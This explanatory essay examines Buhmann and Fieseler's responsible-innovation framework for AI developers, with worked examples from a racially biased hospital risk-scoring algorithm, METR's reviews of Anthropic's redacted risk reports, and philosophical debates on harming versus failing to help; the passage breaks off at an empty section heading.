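# Responsible-innovation frameworks for AI researchers: preventing harm, doing good and sharing in governance

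## What responsible innovation is and where the AI framework came from

Responsible innovation is the effort to steer research and invention towards acceptable purposes and effects while there is still time to change them. Its practitioners ask why an invention should exist and for whom, how the work on it proceeds, and what it will do once people rely on it. They put these questions to the people who will live with the result as well as to its makers. The term comes largely from European research policy. According to *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the British assessment of university research, the European Commission announced in 2011 that it would reorganise European research around "responsible research and innovation" as part of Horizon 2020, its funding programme for 2014 to 2020.

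Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler, communication scholars at BI Norwegian Business School, applied the idea of responsible innovation to AI in *Towards a deliberative framework for responsible innovation in artificial intelligence* (2021). In this article and a longer one a year later, they built a three-part framework in which the people and firms that develop AI have responsibilities to prevent harm, do good and help govern the technology.

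The framework rests on deliberation, which is an open, informed exchange of reasons among the people a decision affects. Its aim is a decision they can broadly accept. Participants owe each other reasons and should change their minds when someone offers a better one, whereas a vote only counts existing preferences and bargaining usually gives the stronger party more. For example, hospital managers choosing software to rank emergency patients could share the error rates with nurses, patients and the supplier, and debate with them which errors the hospital can accept, instead of simply voting. In a summary for NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Buhmann and Fieseler describe deliberation as thoughtful, inclusive discussion that seeks "the attainable consensus", which leaves room for some disagreement at the end. The idea comes from deliberative democracy, a theory strongly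 influenced by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which holds that a decision's legitimacy depends on the public reasoning behind it.

### Why liability and cost-benefit analysis seemed insufficient

Societies already have ways of dealing with harmful inventions. Liability rules require makers to pay for the damage their products do, which gives them a reason to take care. Cost-benefit analysis is used earlier, to decide whether a product should go ahead. An analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and the product goes ahead if the total is positive.

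Both depend on someone predicting the harm before the launch. An analyst cannot count an outcome that nobody has thought of, so a poorly understood product may look better than a well understood one. Liability has a similar gap, because a firm cannot guard against a danger it does not know about, and the law often excuses it. Under the European Union's 1985 directive on product liability, a producer is not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state decides otherwise. A stricter rule, under which the producer pays regardless, compensates victims only after the harm, and only if they can show which product hurt them.

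Some harms from AI are hard to detect in testing or to attribute to one maker. Buhmann and Fieseler's longer article, *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, mentions predictive policing. The software sends patrols to districts with many recorded offences, the extra patrols record more offences there, and the new records go back into the software. This harm develops as the software is used, and a test on last year's records would probably not reveal it. The article also points to slower effects, such as large-scale unemployment, which no single product causes and for which no single maker could be held legally responsible.

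In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma that responsible innovation tries to address. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, firms, users and laws have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Under responsible innovation, researchers should keep looking for effects throughout their work and stay able to change course, because predictions will sometimes be wrong. This supplements courts and risk assessments by starting before them and continuing after them.

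### Anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness

In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten turned this into four dimensions. They developed them partly through a British project in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its engineers wanted to pump water through a hose to a balloon about a kilometre up, as a trial for equipment that might one day spread sunlight-reflecting particles in the stratosphere. The water posed little danger, but people worried about where the trial might lead, which an ordinary risk assessment of the trial would not cover. The team called the trial off in 2012.

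The dimensions are easier to understand with a more ordinary example, such as a research group building a model that predicts which patients will miss a clinic appointment.

Anticipation means systematically asking "what if?" about the uses researchers intend and those they don't. The group considers what a clinic might do with a score for each patient, realises that receptionists could double-book the patients with the worst scores, and decides to design and test the model only for sending reminders.

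Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and the limits of their knowledge. Here, the group has assumed that patients were responsible for every missed appointment. Someone checks and finds that the clinic had moved many of them, so the group decides to relabel its data.

Inclusion means bringing in people from outside the laboratory early enough for their views to influence the work. Because a model of this sort will always make some mistakes, the group lets patients and reception staff decide which is worse, sending a needless reminder or failing to send a needed one, and sets the model's threshold accordingly.

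Responsiveness is the ability to change direction after learning something new. For example, if a pilot shows that patients who share a telephone are missing more appointments than before, the group holds back the release until it has redesigned the reminders. Without responsiveness, a team can foresee a danger, examine its assumptions and consult widely, and then release what it would have released anyway.

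### From sustainable development to three responsibilities

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wrote for research councils and the scientists they fund. Christian Voegtlin and Andreas Scherer, who came from business ethics, asked how innovation could help with global problems of sustainable development. Their paper, *Responsible Innovation and the Innovation of Responsibility*, grew out of a talk Scherer gave in Zurich in January 2014 and appeared in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2017.

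They divided responsible innovation into avoiding harm, doing good and governance, which all fit a concern with sustainability. An innovation that injures people or the planet sets sustainable development back, so innovators have to avoid harm. But a harmless product may also help nobody, and problems of this size call for products, services and technologies that improve matters. A firm that accepts both duties may still fail if its competitors ignore them, or if its suppliers are in ten countries and each country's law stops at the border. Governance is therefore needed to make avoiding harm and doing good feasible. On governance, Scherer and Guido Palazzo had already argued for years that firms should help make public rules and protect public goods, under democratic scrutiny, a position called political corporate social responsibility.

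Voegtlin and Scherer had in mind global schemes in which the parties work out voluntary rules by deliberation. Such rules are soft law, which no court enforces directly, and they were meant to complement and extend national and international legislation. Voegtlin and Scherer cite the Forest Stewardship Council, whose members sit in three chambers, for economic, environmental and social interests, each with a third of the votes. The members together set standards for forestry, and an owner who meets them may sell timber under the council's label. Voegtlin and Scherer conceded that such deliberation runs into problems, and looked to governments and international organisations to help overcome them.

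The four dimensions describe how to proceed, while the three responsibilities describe what researchers are responsible for. A team could follow all four dimensions conscientiously and still produce something harmless but pointless, which would count as a shortcoming only under the duty to do good. That duty doesn't specify whom to ask what "good" means, and inclusion is more useful for this. The two schemes overlap most on governance, because people outside a laboratory need somewhere to make their case and somebody with the power to act on it.

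### The step to AI

The first of the two articles on AI, *Towards a deliberative framework for responsible innovation in artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Technology in Society* in February 2021. Buhmann and Fieseler began with the problem that responsible innovation calls for informed public discussion, but outsiders, and often the developers too, cannot readily see how an AI system works or what it causes. They call this opacity, and it complicates the move from sustainability to AI. An inspector can count the stumps in a forest, but a citizen with reason to object to a credit-scoring model may not know that it exists.

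Their answer was a set of principles for discussion and a division of labour. Everyone should be heard, within reasonable limits, and participants should get help understanding the basic mechanisms of the system under discussion. In *Killer robots, surveillance and lost jobs*, a summary for their employer, BI Norwegian Business School, they wrote that developers should be open about the shortcomings of their technology. Journalists and activists should translate between the experts who can inspect a system and the public who may feel its effects, and should publicise its failures. They insisted that a system's opacity is no excuse for resisting public scrutiny.

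The NTNU summary also acknowledges that companies seem unlikely to settle such matters by deliberation, because they have their own interests and have more power and better information than the people they would be talking to. Journalists and activists are included partly to make up for this, on the condition that they play their part well and in a deliberative spirit. That condition is demanding for activists, who usually aim to win.

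The longer article came out in *Business Ethics Quarterly*. NTNU's notice *Publication solutions for responsible AI* (2022) announced it on 25 January 2022 as offering a new framework of AI responsibilities. The journal did not print it until January 2023, so citations to 2022 and to 2023 refer to the same text. Both the article and the notice belong to a project on algorithmic accountability funded by the Norwegian Research Council.

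Here Buhmann and Fieseler take the division into avoiding harm, doing good and governance from Voegtlin and Scherer, and add that their own 2021 article had already applied it to principles for AI. The longer article is more detailed, and considers each of the three responsibilities in relation to three kinds of concern about AI systems: their data, their effects and their opacity. By 2022 there were many ethical guidelines for AI, and most envisaged companies working with governments and civil society, but few explained which people should take part, or how. Buhmann and Fieseler therefore ask the narrower question of what role the AI industry itself should have, and they move much of the work of mediation from the press to small groups of citizens who study a question together.

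### The link to biomedical ethics

Wong (2024) gives a different account of the framework's origins. In *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, which uses the framework to assess software that flags hateful posts, Wong traces the framework to principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard. Principlists give doctors four principles to weigh in difficult cases: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. In Wong's reading, the responsibility to prevent harm corresponds to autonomy and non-maleficence, and the obligation to do good corresponds to beneficence and justice.

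The framework does resemble the principles of biomedical ethics, but Buhmann and Fieseler describe their sources differently. Their 2022 article does not cite Beauchamp and Childress, and neither does the work of Voegtlin and Scherer, who arrived at "avoid harm" and "do good" through sustainability. Wong cites Buhmann and Fieseler's 2021 article, however, and Beauchamp and Childress may still have influenced that earlier text. Biomedical ethics also influenced the framework indirectly, because Buhmann and Fieseler adapted the work of Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls as well as that of Voegtlin and Scherer. In 2019, Floridi and Cowls compared several prominent sets of AI principles and reduced them to five. Four are the biomedical principles, and the fifth is explicability, which requires that people be able to understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it.

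Buhmann and Fieseler adopted this material with objections that also count against Wong's pairing. They questioned why autonomy and justice should be separate principles, since each involves both avoiding harm and doing good. Protecting people's power to decide avoids harm, while furthering their autonomy does good. Similarly, avoiding unfairness belongs with avoiding harm, and promoting diversity and inclusion belongs with doing good. Wong instead puts autonomy entirely under avoiding harm and justice entirely under doing good. If a lending model turned down sound applicants from one ethnic group, Buhmann and Fieseler would class this as harm that the developers must prevent. Under Wong's pairing, it would be a failure to provide a benefit, and most people hold each other less strictly to a duty to help than to a duty not to injure.

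They also saw a problem with how Floridi and Cowls treat explicability. Floridi and Cowls list it beside the other principles, but all the others depend on it, because nobody can check whether a system is fair without some idea of how it works. The three-part framework makes explicability a task within each of the responsibilities.

The responsibility to govern has no counterpart among the biomedical principles, and Wong does not assign it one. Medicine perhaps had less need for such a principle, because a doctor who weighs a patient's wishes against the patient's health is licensed and often has an ethics committee to consult and malpractice law to answer to. AI developers have far fewer such institutions, and people who draft principles for AI have tended to overlook this. Buhmann and Fieseler cite a 2020 study by Thilo Hagendorff, who examined twenty-two sets of guidelines and found that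 they rarely dealt with governance. Buhmann and Fieseler found the same omission in Floridi and Cowls, and filled it by drawing on Voegtlin and Scherer.

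## How the framework is built

Buhmann and Fieseler (2022) arranged nine responsibilities in a grid. The columns are the responsibilities to prevent harm, to do good and to govern. The rows are concerns about a system's data (evidence), its effects (outcome) and its opacity (epistemic).

| Concern | Prevent harm | Do good | Govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Use sound data, and use them properly | Choose data and methods that promote fairness and well-being | Keep misleading evidence out of AI systems |
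| Outcome | Protect people's autonomy and avoid discrimination | Further justice and agreed aims, such as the UN's development goals | Monitor direct and indirect effects |
| Epistemic | Find and disclose where a system may be wrong | Build knowledge and trust, so that people use helpful systems | Examine systems and make their effects traceable |

The first two columns are about a system and the people it affects. The third is about institutions, such as auditors or complaints procedures.

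### Evidence, outcome and epistemic concerns

Buhmann and Fieseler took the three concerns from two reviews of the ethics of algorithms, one by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues (2016) and one by Andreas Tsamados and colleagues (2021).

Evidence concerns arise because most AI systems find patterns in past data and use them to estimate what is probable. The estimate may be wrong because the records are incomplete or incorrect, but accurate records can mislead too. A school's model might show that pupils who borrow many library books get better marks. Even if that pattern is real, the borrowing may not cause the better marks, in which case making every pupil borrow more would do little to improve them. Buhmann and Fieseler also include among evidence concerns the use of data that was unethical to use, and faults in the model or the whole system.

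Outcome concerns cover direct and indirect harm. The main example of direct harm is discrimination, which can come from designers' choices or from human prejudice in the records a system learns from. Some systems make an existing disadvantage worse. A low credit score makes borrowing more expensive, which keeps a poor family poor and its next score low. Indirect harm comes from the wider use of AI, often over years. Buhmann and Fieseler mention unemployment and changes in how people see the world. For example, bank staff may come to think of customers as the types a profiling system sorts them into, or a news feed may narrow what its readers see without their noticing.

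Epistemic concerns are about knowledge, and include anything that makes it difficult to detect a harm, find its cause or decide who is responsible, such as a complicated model or a decision that passes through software from four suppliers. Buhmann and Fieseler suggest that these concerns are what distinguish AI from other ethically difficult fields, such as biotechnology. The difference may be one of degree. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, but they could run trials to test whether it worked. Trials are harder to run on software that keeps changing after its release.

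### Strategic, expert and true opacity

Opacity, the source of the epistemic concerns, can have different causes, and Buhmann and Fieseler distinguish three kinds.

Strategic opacity occurs when a firm could explain its system, or let others trace the system's effects, but chooses not to. The firm may want to protect its users' privacy or stay ahead of competitors, which is fairly uncontroversial, or it may want to escape regulation and blame. A current example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR access to private data but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds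 that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. They also can't easily tell why Anthropic wanted the redactions. If every developer progressed faster, the result might be dangerous, and Anthropic would also lose its lead, so caution and self-interest could each explain them.

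Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also had a public and a private version. METR saw the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would find it hard to decide who was right.

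Expert opacity means that specialists can understand a system or its effects but other people cannot. A firm may cause it accidentally by publishing so much technical detail that citizens can't find what matters. (If the firm does this on purpose, Buhmann and Fieseler class the opacity as strategic.) An earlier review by METR (2026), from May, contains a likely example. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR concluded that the results were weak evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A reader without training in survey methods could miss all of these problems.

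True opacity affects developers too. Programmers reuse code from shared libraries and treat parts of their own systems as black boxes, and a system may change as people use it. Buhmann and Fieseler argue that explanation and training cannot remove this kind of opacity, because nobody yet understands the system well enough to teach others about it. People have to learn about it gradually, by observing it in use.

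METR's November assessment is also an example of true opacity. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what it meant. If Anthropic published everything, it would end the strategic opacity, but readers would share the researchers' uncertainty. That uncertainty is more about how AI is affecting the pace of research than about the inside of a model, though Buhmann and Fieseler's definition covers both.

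### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, found that all three concerns applied to a commercial product that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Many hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

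The researchers studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of medical need.

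Cost and need are closely related, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty travelling to a clinic or getting away from work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because the software predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups, it underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and better cost predictions would not have helped.

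To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of the patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working product would probably not achieve this, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. But when the researchers trained their own models, predicting active chronic conditions instead of total cost still nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

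The doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a new statistical method.

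The evidence fault was using cost as a measure of need. Even if all the insurance claims were accurate, the conclusion drawn from them would still have been wrong. The outcome fault was that healthier White patients got places ahead of sicker Black patients.

The epistemic fault was that the bias was so hard to discover. Firms usually keep such algorithms secret (strategic opacity), so outside researchers can rarely see what a product predicts or the data behind it. Obermeyer and colleagues had what they called a rare opportunity to examine both.

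The manufacturer's own position is harder to classify. The company seems not to have known about the bias, and Buhmann and Fieseler count uncertainty about which variables are problematic as true opacity. But this bias was simple to explain once somebody compared the scores with the patients' health. The industry had been checking its products against cost instead. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, for example, judged them by how well they predicted cost, which did not reveal the problem. Some of what developers don't know about their systems may be due more to a check nobody has thought to make than to true opacity.

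### Three responsibilities or five principles

Buhmann and Fieseler built the grid partly in reply to the five principles in Floridi and Cowls's *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). Floridi and Cowls feared that organisations would shop around among the many competing lists of AI principles for the most convenient one. They took 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration, and fitted them all under five headings:

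- beneficence, or doing good to people and the planet
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm, including breaches of privacy
- autonomy, which means that people keep the power to decide which decisions to hand over to machines
- justice, which includes both avoiding unfairness and sharing the benefits
- explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?)

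Buhmann and Fieseler object that autonomy and justice overlap with the other principles. Floridi and Cowls could reply that they were summarising what organisations had already written, and that those organisations used the words loosely. Floridi and Cowls themselves say that the meaning of each principle is contested. Overlap is tolerable in a summary, but it makes it harder for a manager to divide up the work. If one person is in charge of justice and another of avoiding harm, each may assume that the other is checking for bias.

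The other four principles depend on explicability, as Buhmann and Fieseler say and Floridi and Cowls had already explained. People must understand what good or harm AI is doing before they can promote the good and prevent the harm. They need to know how a system would act in their place before they can sensibly decide whether to let it. And justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong.

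Buhmann and Fieseler's objection that governance is missing is stronger. Accountability is part of explicability, so Floridi and Cowls do ask who should answer for a system. But none of their five principles gives anyone a duty to set up the body that person would answer to. They expected governance to come later, through laws, technical standards and good practice based on the principles. AI4People, a European forum that Floridi chaired, had already used the principles to draw up twenty recommendations for the European Commission, including audits of AI systems and ways for people to seek redress. Buhmann and Fieseler moved governance into the framework, which makes it a duty for the firms that develop AI as well as for legislators.

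### Overlaps in the grid

The grid's nine cells also overlap, and the repair to the health-care software fits four of them. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed what the software predicted, they prevented harm by replacing misleading evidence and reducing discrimination. They also did good by choosing data that would promote fairness and by directing more help to people who needed it.

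The overlap between evidence and outcome is a minor problem. Evidence is the cause and outcome the effect, and both are worth checking because a team may correct its data and still get unequal results.

The overlap between preventing harm and doing good is more serious. Buhmann and Fieseler put avoiding bias under the first and promoting fairness under the second, but a less biased system is generally a fairer one. Whether the health-care software harmed the patients it passed over, or only failed to help them, depends on the comparison. They were no worse off than if there had been no programme, but many of them would have had a place if the hospital had selected patients by medical need. Buhmann and Fieseler treat unfairness as a harm, which fits the second comparison, but nothing in the grid explains why that comparison is right. Whether the patients were harmed affects how much people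 can demand of the manufacturer.

The governance column seems at first to repeat the other two. Its three cells in the printed grid refer only to governing each row's responsibilities to avoid harm and do good. In the text, Buhmann and Fieseler explain governance of evidence as preventing the use of inconclusive and misguided evidence, which is almost exactly what the grid requires under preventing harm.

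They defend the distinction by arguing that governance works at a "meta-level", making the other responsibilities achievable. This holds up in the health-care case. The manufacturer could prevent a harm by correcting its software but do nothing to govern, leaving hospitals with no means of inspecting the next version. The duties are therefore different, even though their descriptions are nearly the same.

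The epistemic row is one of three, but the other two depend on it, which is the same double role that Buhmann and Fieseler criticised in explicability. They acknowledge this and conclude that governing the epistemic responsibilities is pivotal. This at least gives the grid an order of priority, so a firm or government that can fund only one new institution should probably start with one that can inspect systems.

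Duties in the epistemic row can also conflict. Developers should prevent harm by disclosing where a system may be wrong, but they should also do good by building enough trust that people don't avoid useful systems out of fear or ignorance. If the manufacturer had announced the bias as soon as it was confirmed, some hospitals might have switched the software off, and patients it had correctly identified might have lost their extra care. Buhmann and Fieseler recognise a related conflict, in which demands for transparency take resources away from making systems more accurate. They don't rank these duties, and expect governance to find a balance that business and society can both accept as legitimate.

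## The responsibilities to prevent harm and to do good

The first two columns of the grid contain six tasks for AI developers. Buhmann and Fieseler describe each one in a sentence or two, mostly with phrases from published AI guidelines, so developers have to work out what each task involves. The developers of the health-care algorithm sold hospitals a prediction of what patients would cost, which the hospitals used to judge who needed care. The six tasks would have taken these developers anywhere from an afternoon to several years each.

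### Preventing harm

The evidence task is to use sound data properly. Before selling the product, the developers should have checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. They probably had the records to do this, because the manufacturer later ran the comparison on its own national data.

Buhmann and Fieseler place security and the integrity of processing under the same task. The insurance claims used by the software would attract thieves, so the firm had to protect them and consider how people might distort them. If a clinic billed for more procedures, its patients would look more expensive, and the software would move them up the queue even though they were no sicker.

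The outcome task combines avoiding discrimination with protecting autonomy. The bias arose even though the developers had not given the software the patients' race, which many people would consider the fair choice. Leaving race out can even hide a bias, because nobody can compare Black and White patients' scores without knowing each patient's race. The developers therefore needed records of race for testing, though not for scoring, and would have had to protect this additional private information.

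Autonomy is harder to protect in such a system, because patients can hardly object to a score they have never heard of. Protecting it would have required at least telling patients that software was helping to choose who got extra care, and letting them ask for a place. That was mainly the hospitals' job, but the developers could have supplied a plain explanation for hospitals to give patients.

The epistemic task is to find out where a system may be wrong and to tell people. Hospitals could probably have learned that the product predicted cost, but a warning that Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same score would have been more useful, since doctors deciding on borderline cases could have acted on it. The examples in the grid also include monitoring and audits, which continue after a product's release, so a single test beforehand would not have been enough.

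### Doing good

The responsibility to do good includes choosing data and methods for their potential to promote fairness and well-being, which goes further than avoiding bad data. If the developers had counted each patient's active illnesses from the start, they would have had a sound measure of need, but the sickest patients are not always the ones an extra nurse helps most. Someone with badly controlled diabetes may gain more than someone with a longer list of stable conditions. To select patients by how much they would gain, the developers would have had to know how similar patients fared with and without the programme, ideally from a randomised trial. Such a trial is slow and expensive, and few people would call a product harmful because its makers had not run one.

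The outcome task is to further justice and agreed aims, such as the seventeen Sustainable Development Goals that United Nations members adopted in 2015. These goals include better health and less inequality. The developers would have had to ask whether the programme's patients became healthier and whether the gap between Black and White patients narrowed, as well as how accurate the software's predictions were. Their influence was limited because hospitals decided how many places to fund, and better software could only change which patients received them.

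The epistemic task is to build enough knowledge and trust that people don't leave a useful system unused out of fear or ignorance. More trust is good only if the system deserves it, and hospitals had trusted the original software too much. After correcting it, the developers could have published its results for each patient group and let outsiders repeat the tests. A hospital with good reason to distrust the product could then have checked whether that reason still applied.

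### Why bias counts as a harm

It may seem odd to call a biased selection a harm, because a patient who never gets a place in a care programme loses nothing she had before. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the British philosopher Philippa Foot proposed that people do harm when they start or sustain a sequence of events that ends in injury, and merely allow harm when they fail to stop a sequence already under way. The patients had diabetes and heart disease before the software scored anyone, so on Foot's account the developers look more like people who failed to help than people who injured somebody.

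The case for calling it a harm depends on what the patients were already owed. In *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an institution with a duty to provide a benefit owes equal concern to everyone it should be serving. A town with a duty to repair its roads, for example, must not repair only those in the mayor's district. A hospital that promises extra care to its sickest patients has plausibly taken on a similar duty. If its software passes over some of them, they lose the fair chance at that care that they were owed.

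Buhmann and Fieseler could use this to defend putting bias and justice in different columns. Developers avoid bias when they respect the claims people already have, and further justice when they improve the position of people who have no such claim yet. Counting diagnosed illnesses instead of costs would avoid bias, but it would still miss people who had no diagnosis because they could not afford or reach a doctor. Finding those people and persuading hospitals to take them on would further justice.

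However, the line between harming people and failing to help them depends on what one thinks people are owed. Someone who believes that everyone has a right to health care would say that ignoring the undiagnosed patients was also a harm.

### Negative and positive duties

Philosophers call preventing harm a negative duty, a duty not to injure, and doing good a positive duty, a duty to give aid. Foot compared their strength in 1967, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, using two medical cases. In one, doctors have a scarce drug that could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. In the other, they could save five patients by killing a man and making a serum from his body. In both cases, saving the five means that one person dies, yet nearly everyone would give the drug to the five and refuse to make the serum. Foot argued that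 the drug case involves only duties to give aid, so the doctors may help the larger number, whereas making the serum would break the stricter duty not to injure.

A care programme with a fixed number of places resembles the scarce drug. Correcting the software meant that some healthier White patients would miss out on a place, but giving a place to someone sicker does not injure those patients. The developers could therefore correct the software without breaking a negative duty to anyone.

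Immanuel Kant gave another reason for treating the two kinds of duty differently. A duty to help others leaves some choice about whom to help, when and how much, while a duty not to kill leaves almost none. A laboratory can avoid poisoning anyone, but it cannot work on all seventeen of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If it chooses clean water, people who wanted better schools have no particular complaint against it. A general duty to do good is therefore hard to enforce.

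Other philosophers doubt that the difference between harming and failing to help matters so much. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond, to keep their clothes clean, does something seriously wrong, and that people who could cheaply prevent deaths abroad are in much the same position. James Rachels (1975) imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches. The second man seems as bad as the first. Both examples involve an easy rescue, though, whereas a trial of a care programme can cost millions. They show that failing to help can be as bad as injuring someone, but not that it usually is.

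A person's role or promises can also make a positive duty strict. A lifeguard, for example, is obliged to rescue swimmers. A firm that sells software for finding patients who need care has likewise taken on more responsibility than a mathematician who proves a theorem about the same kind of software. The strength of the duty to do good should therefore vary with what developers have undertaken to do, but the grid does not reflect this.

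Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) also complicates the contrast between negative and positive duties. It points out that even a right not to be attacked requires a good deal of positive work, such as paying for police and courts. The same is true of preventing harm in AI, since audits, records for testing and warnings all take money and staff. The only effortless way to comply is to release nothing. In the health-care case, that would have satisfied the whole harm column, and so any framework with only negative duties, but hospitals would have gone on choosing patients by some other method, perhaps a worse one.

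### When the two duties conflict

Dual-use research, which has both peaceful and hostile uses, can bring the duties to prevent harm and to do good into direct conflict. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a case at their small American company, whose software invented possible drug molecules and marked down the toxic ones. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, they set it to favour toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. They wrote that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to make such a list again.

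A laboratory with a new method for predicting toxicity would have to decide whether to publish it. Drug companies could use the method to discard dangerous compounds early, but someone could also use it to search for poisons.

Suppose that publishing a paper would, on average, prevent ten deaths through safer medicines and lead to four through misuse. A researcher who weighs harms and benefits equally would publish, but one who thinks contributing to a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one would not, because the four deaths would count as twelve. In general, if B is the expected benefit, H the expected harm and k the extra weight on harm, the researcher should publish only if B is greater than k × H. Buhmann and Fieseler give no value for k, and philosophers disagree about it.

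The sum is also less definite than it looks. Some people think the researcher bears less responsibility because the poisoner would do the killing. The estimates of B and H may be little better than guesses, particularly when the harm is very unlikely and very large. Researchers can sometimes avoid the choice by giving the method only to laboratories they have vetted, or by publishing the findings without the code. Either step gives up some of the benefit to remove more of the risk.

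### Who decides what is good

Developers who accept a duty to do good usually decide for themselves what counts as good. Ben Green, then a Harvard doctoral student who studied how cities and courts use data science, objected to this practice in work on "AI for social good". Companies and universities attach that label to projects in fields such as health, energy and criminal justice. In TWIML's podcast interview *AI for Social Good*, Green said such projects lacked a grounded definition of "good" and a theory of change, meaning an account of how the project would lead to the intended improvement.

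VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) describes a centre at the University of Southern California that set out to use AI on the hardest social problems. One of its projects tried to identify which crimes in Los Angeles were gang-related. A police department might value faster classification, but a teenager wrongly linked to a gang would not. Green objected that the project ignored the racial aspects of the issue. The article recommends asking what good a project does, for whom, and whether only AI can provide it.

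In *"Good" Isn't Good Enough*, Green worries that computer scientists' theory of change works like a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best-looking next step and never plans further ahead. For example, a tool that makes bail decisions slightly more consistent might be an improvement this year but make the bail system harder to replace later. Green argues that computer scientists should examine their own political commitments, consider the long-term effects of their interventions and stop ranking technical knowledge above other kinds.

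Writing from an AI institute in Mumbai, Moore (2019) made a similar complaint in *AI for Not Bad*. He found "social good" too vague to provide sufficient criteria for judging a project. His more modest term, "not bad", would commit developers to little beyond preventing harm. The objection is still current. In *Reframing Impact* (2026), an AI Now Institute interview series published before that year's AI summit in India, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin criticises industry and international organisations for treating complicated political questions as technical ones under the heading of "AI for good".

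The UN's goals narrow the choice only a little, because they include economic growth as well as health and equality, and almost any product serves at least one of them. Developers could have claimed that even the uncorrected health-care software served the health goal, since hospitals that find expensive patients early can save money and treat more people. Predicting cost was a mistake only for someone who thought the software's purpose was to help the sickest patients.

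Supporters of responsible innovation reply that the people affected should settle the aims by deliberation. In *Grand Societal Challenges and Responsible Innovation*, Voegtlin, Scherer and colleagues (2021) argue that problems such as poverty and climate change are "value-laden". People with different values disagree about what poverty is, how to reduce it and how much to spend. Progress on one problem can also set back another. The fall in air traffic during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, may have helped the climate but put people out of work. Voegtlin and colleagues criticise firms that rank other people's demands with their own management tools, and founders who choose a cause without really involving the people it is meant to benefit. They hope instead for a meta-consensus, which in the theory of deliberation usually means agreement on which values and options deserve consideration,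 even if people disagree about which should win.

Both sides agree that "good" has no settled definition. Green sees this as a gap in the research, while Voegtlin and colleagues see it as a reason not to let any single party define the term in advance. Their reply works well against the demand for a definition, but it is weaker against the complaint that developers decide what counts as good, because a research team normally chooses its problem, data and funding long before any forum meets. By then participants may be able to discuss how to build the system but not whether to build it. A forum of patients and nurses might conclude that a hospital needed more nurses and no software, and a software company would have little reason to convene a forum that could reach that conclusion.

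### How often papers name a need or a harm

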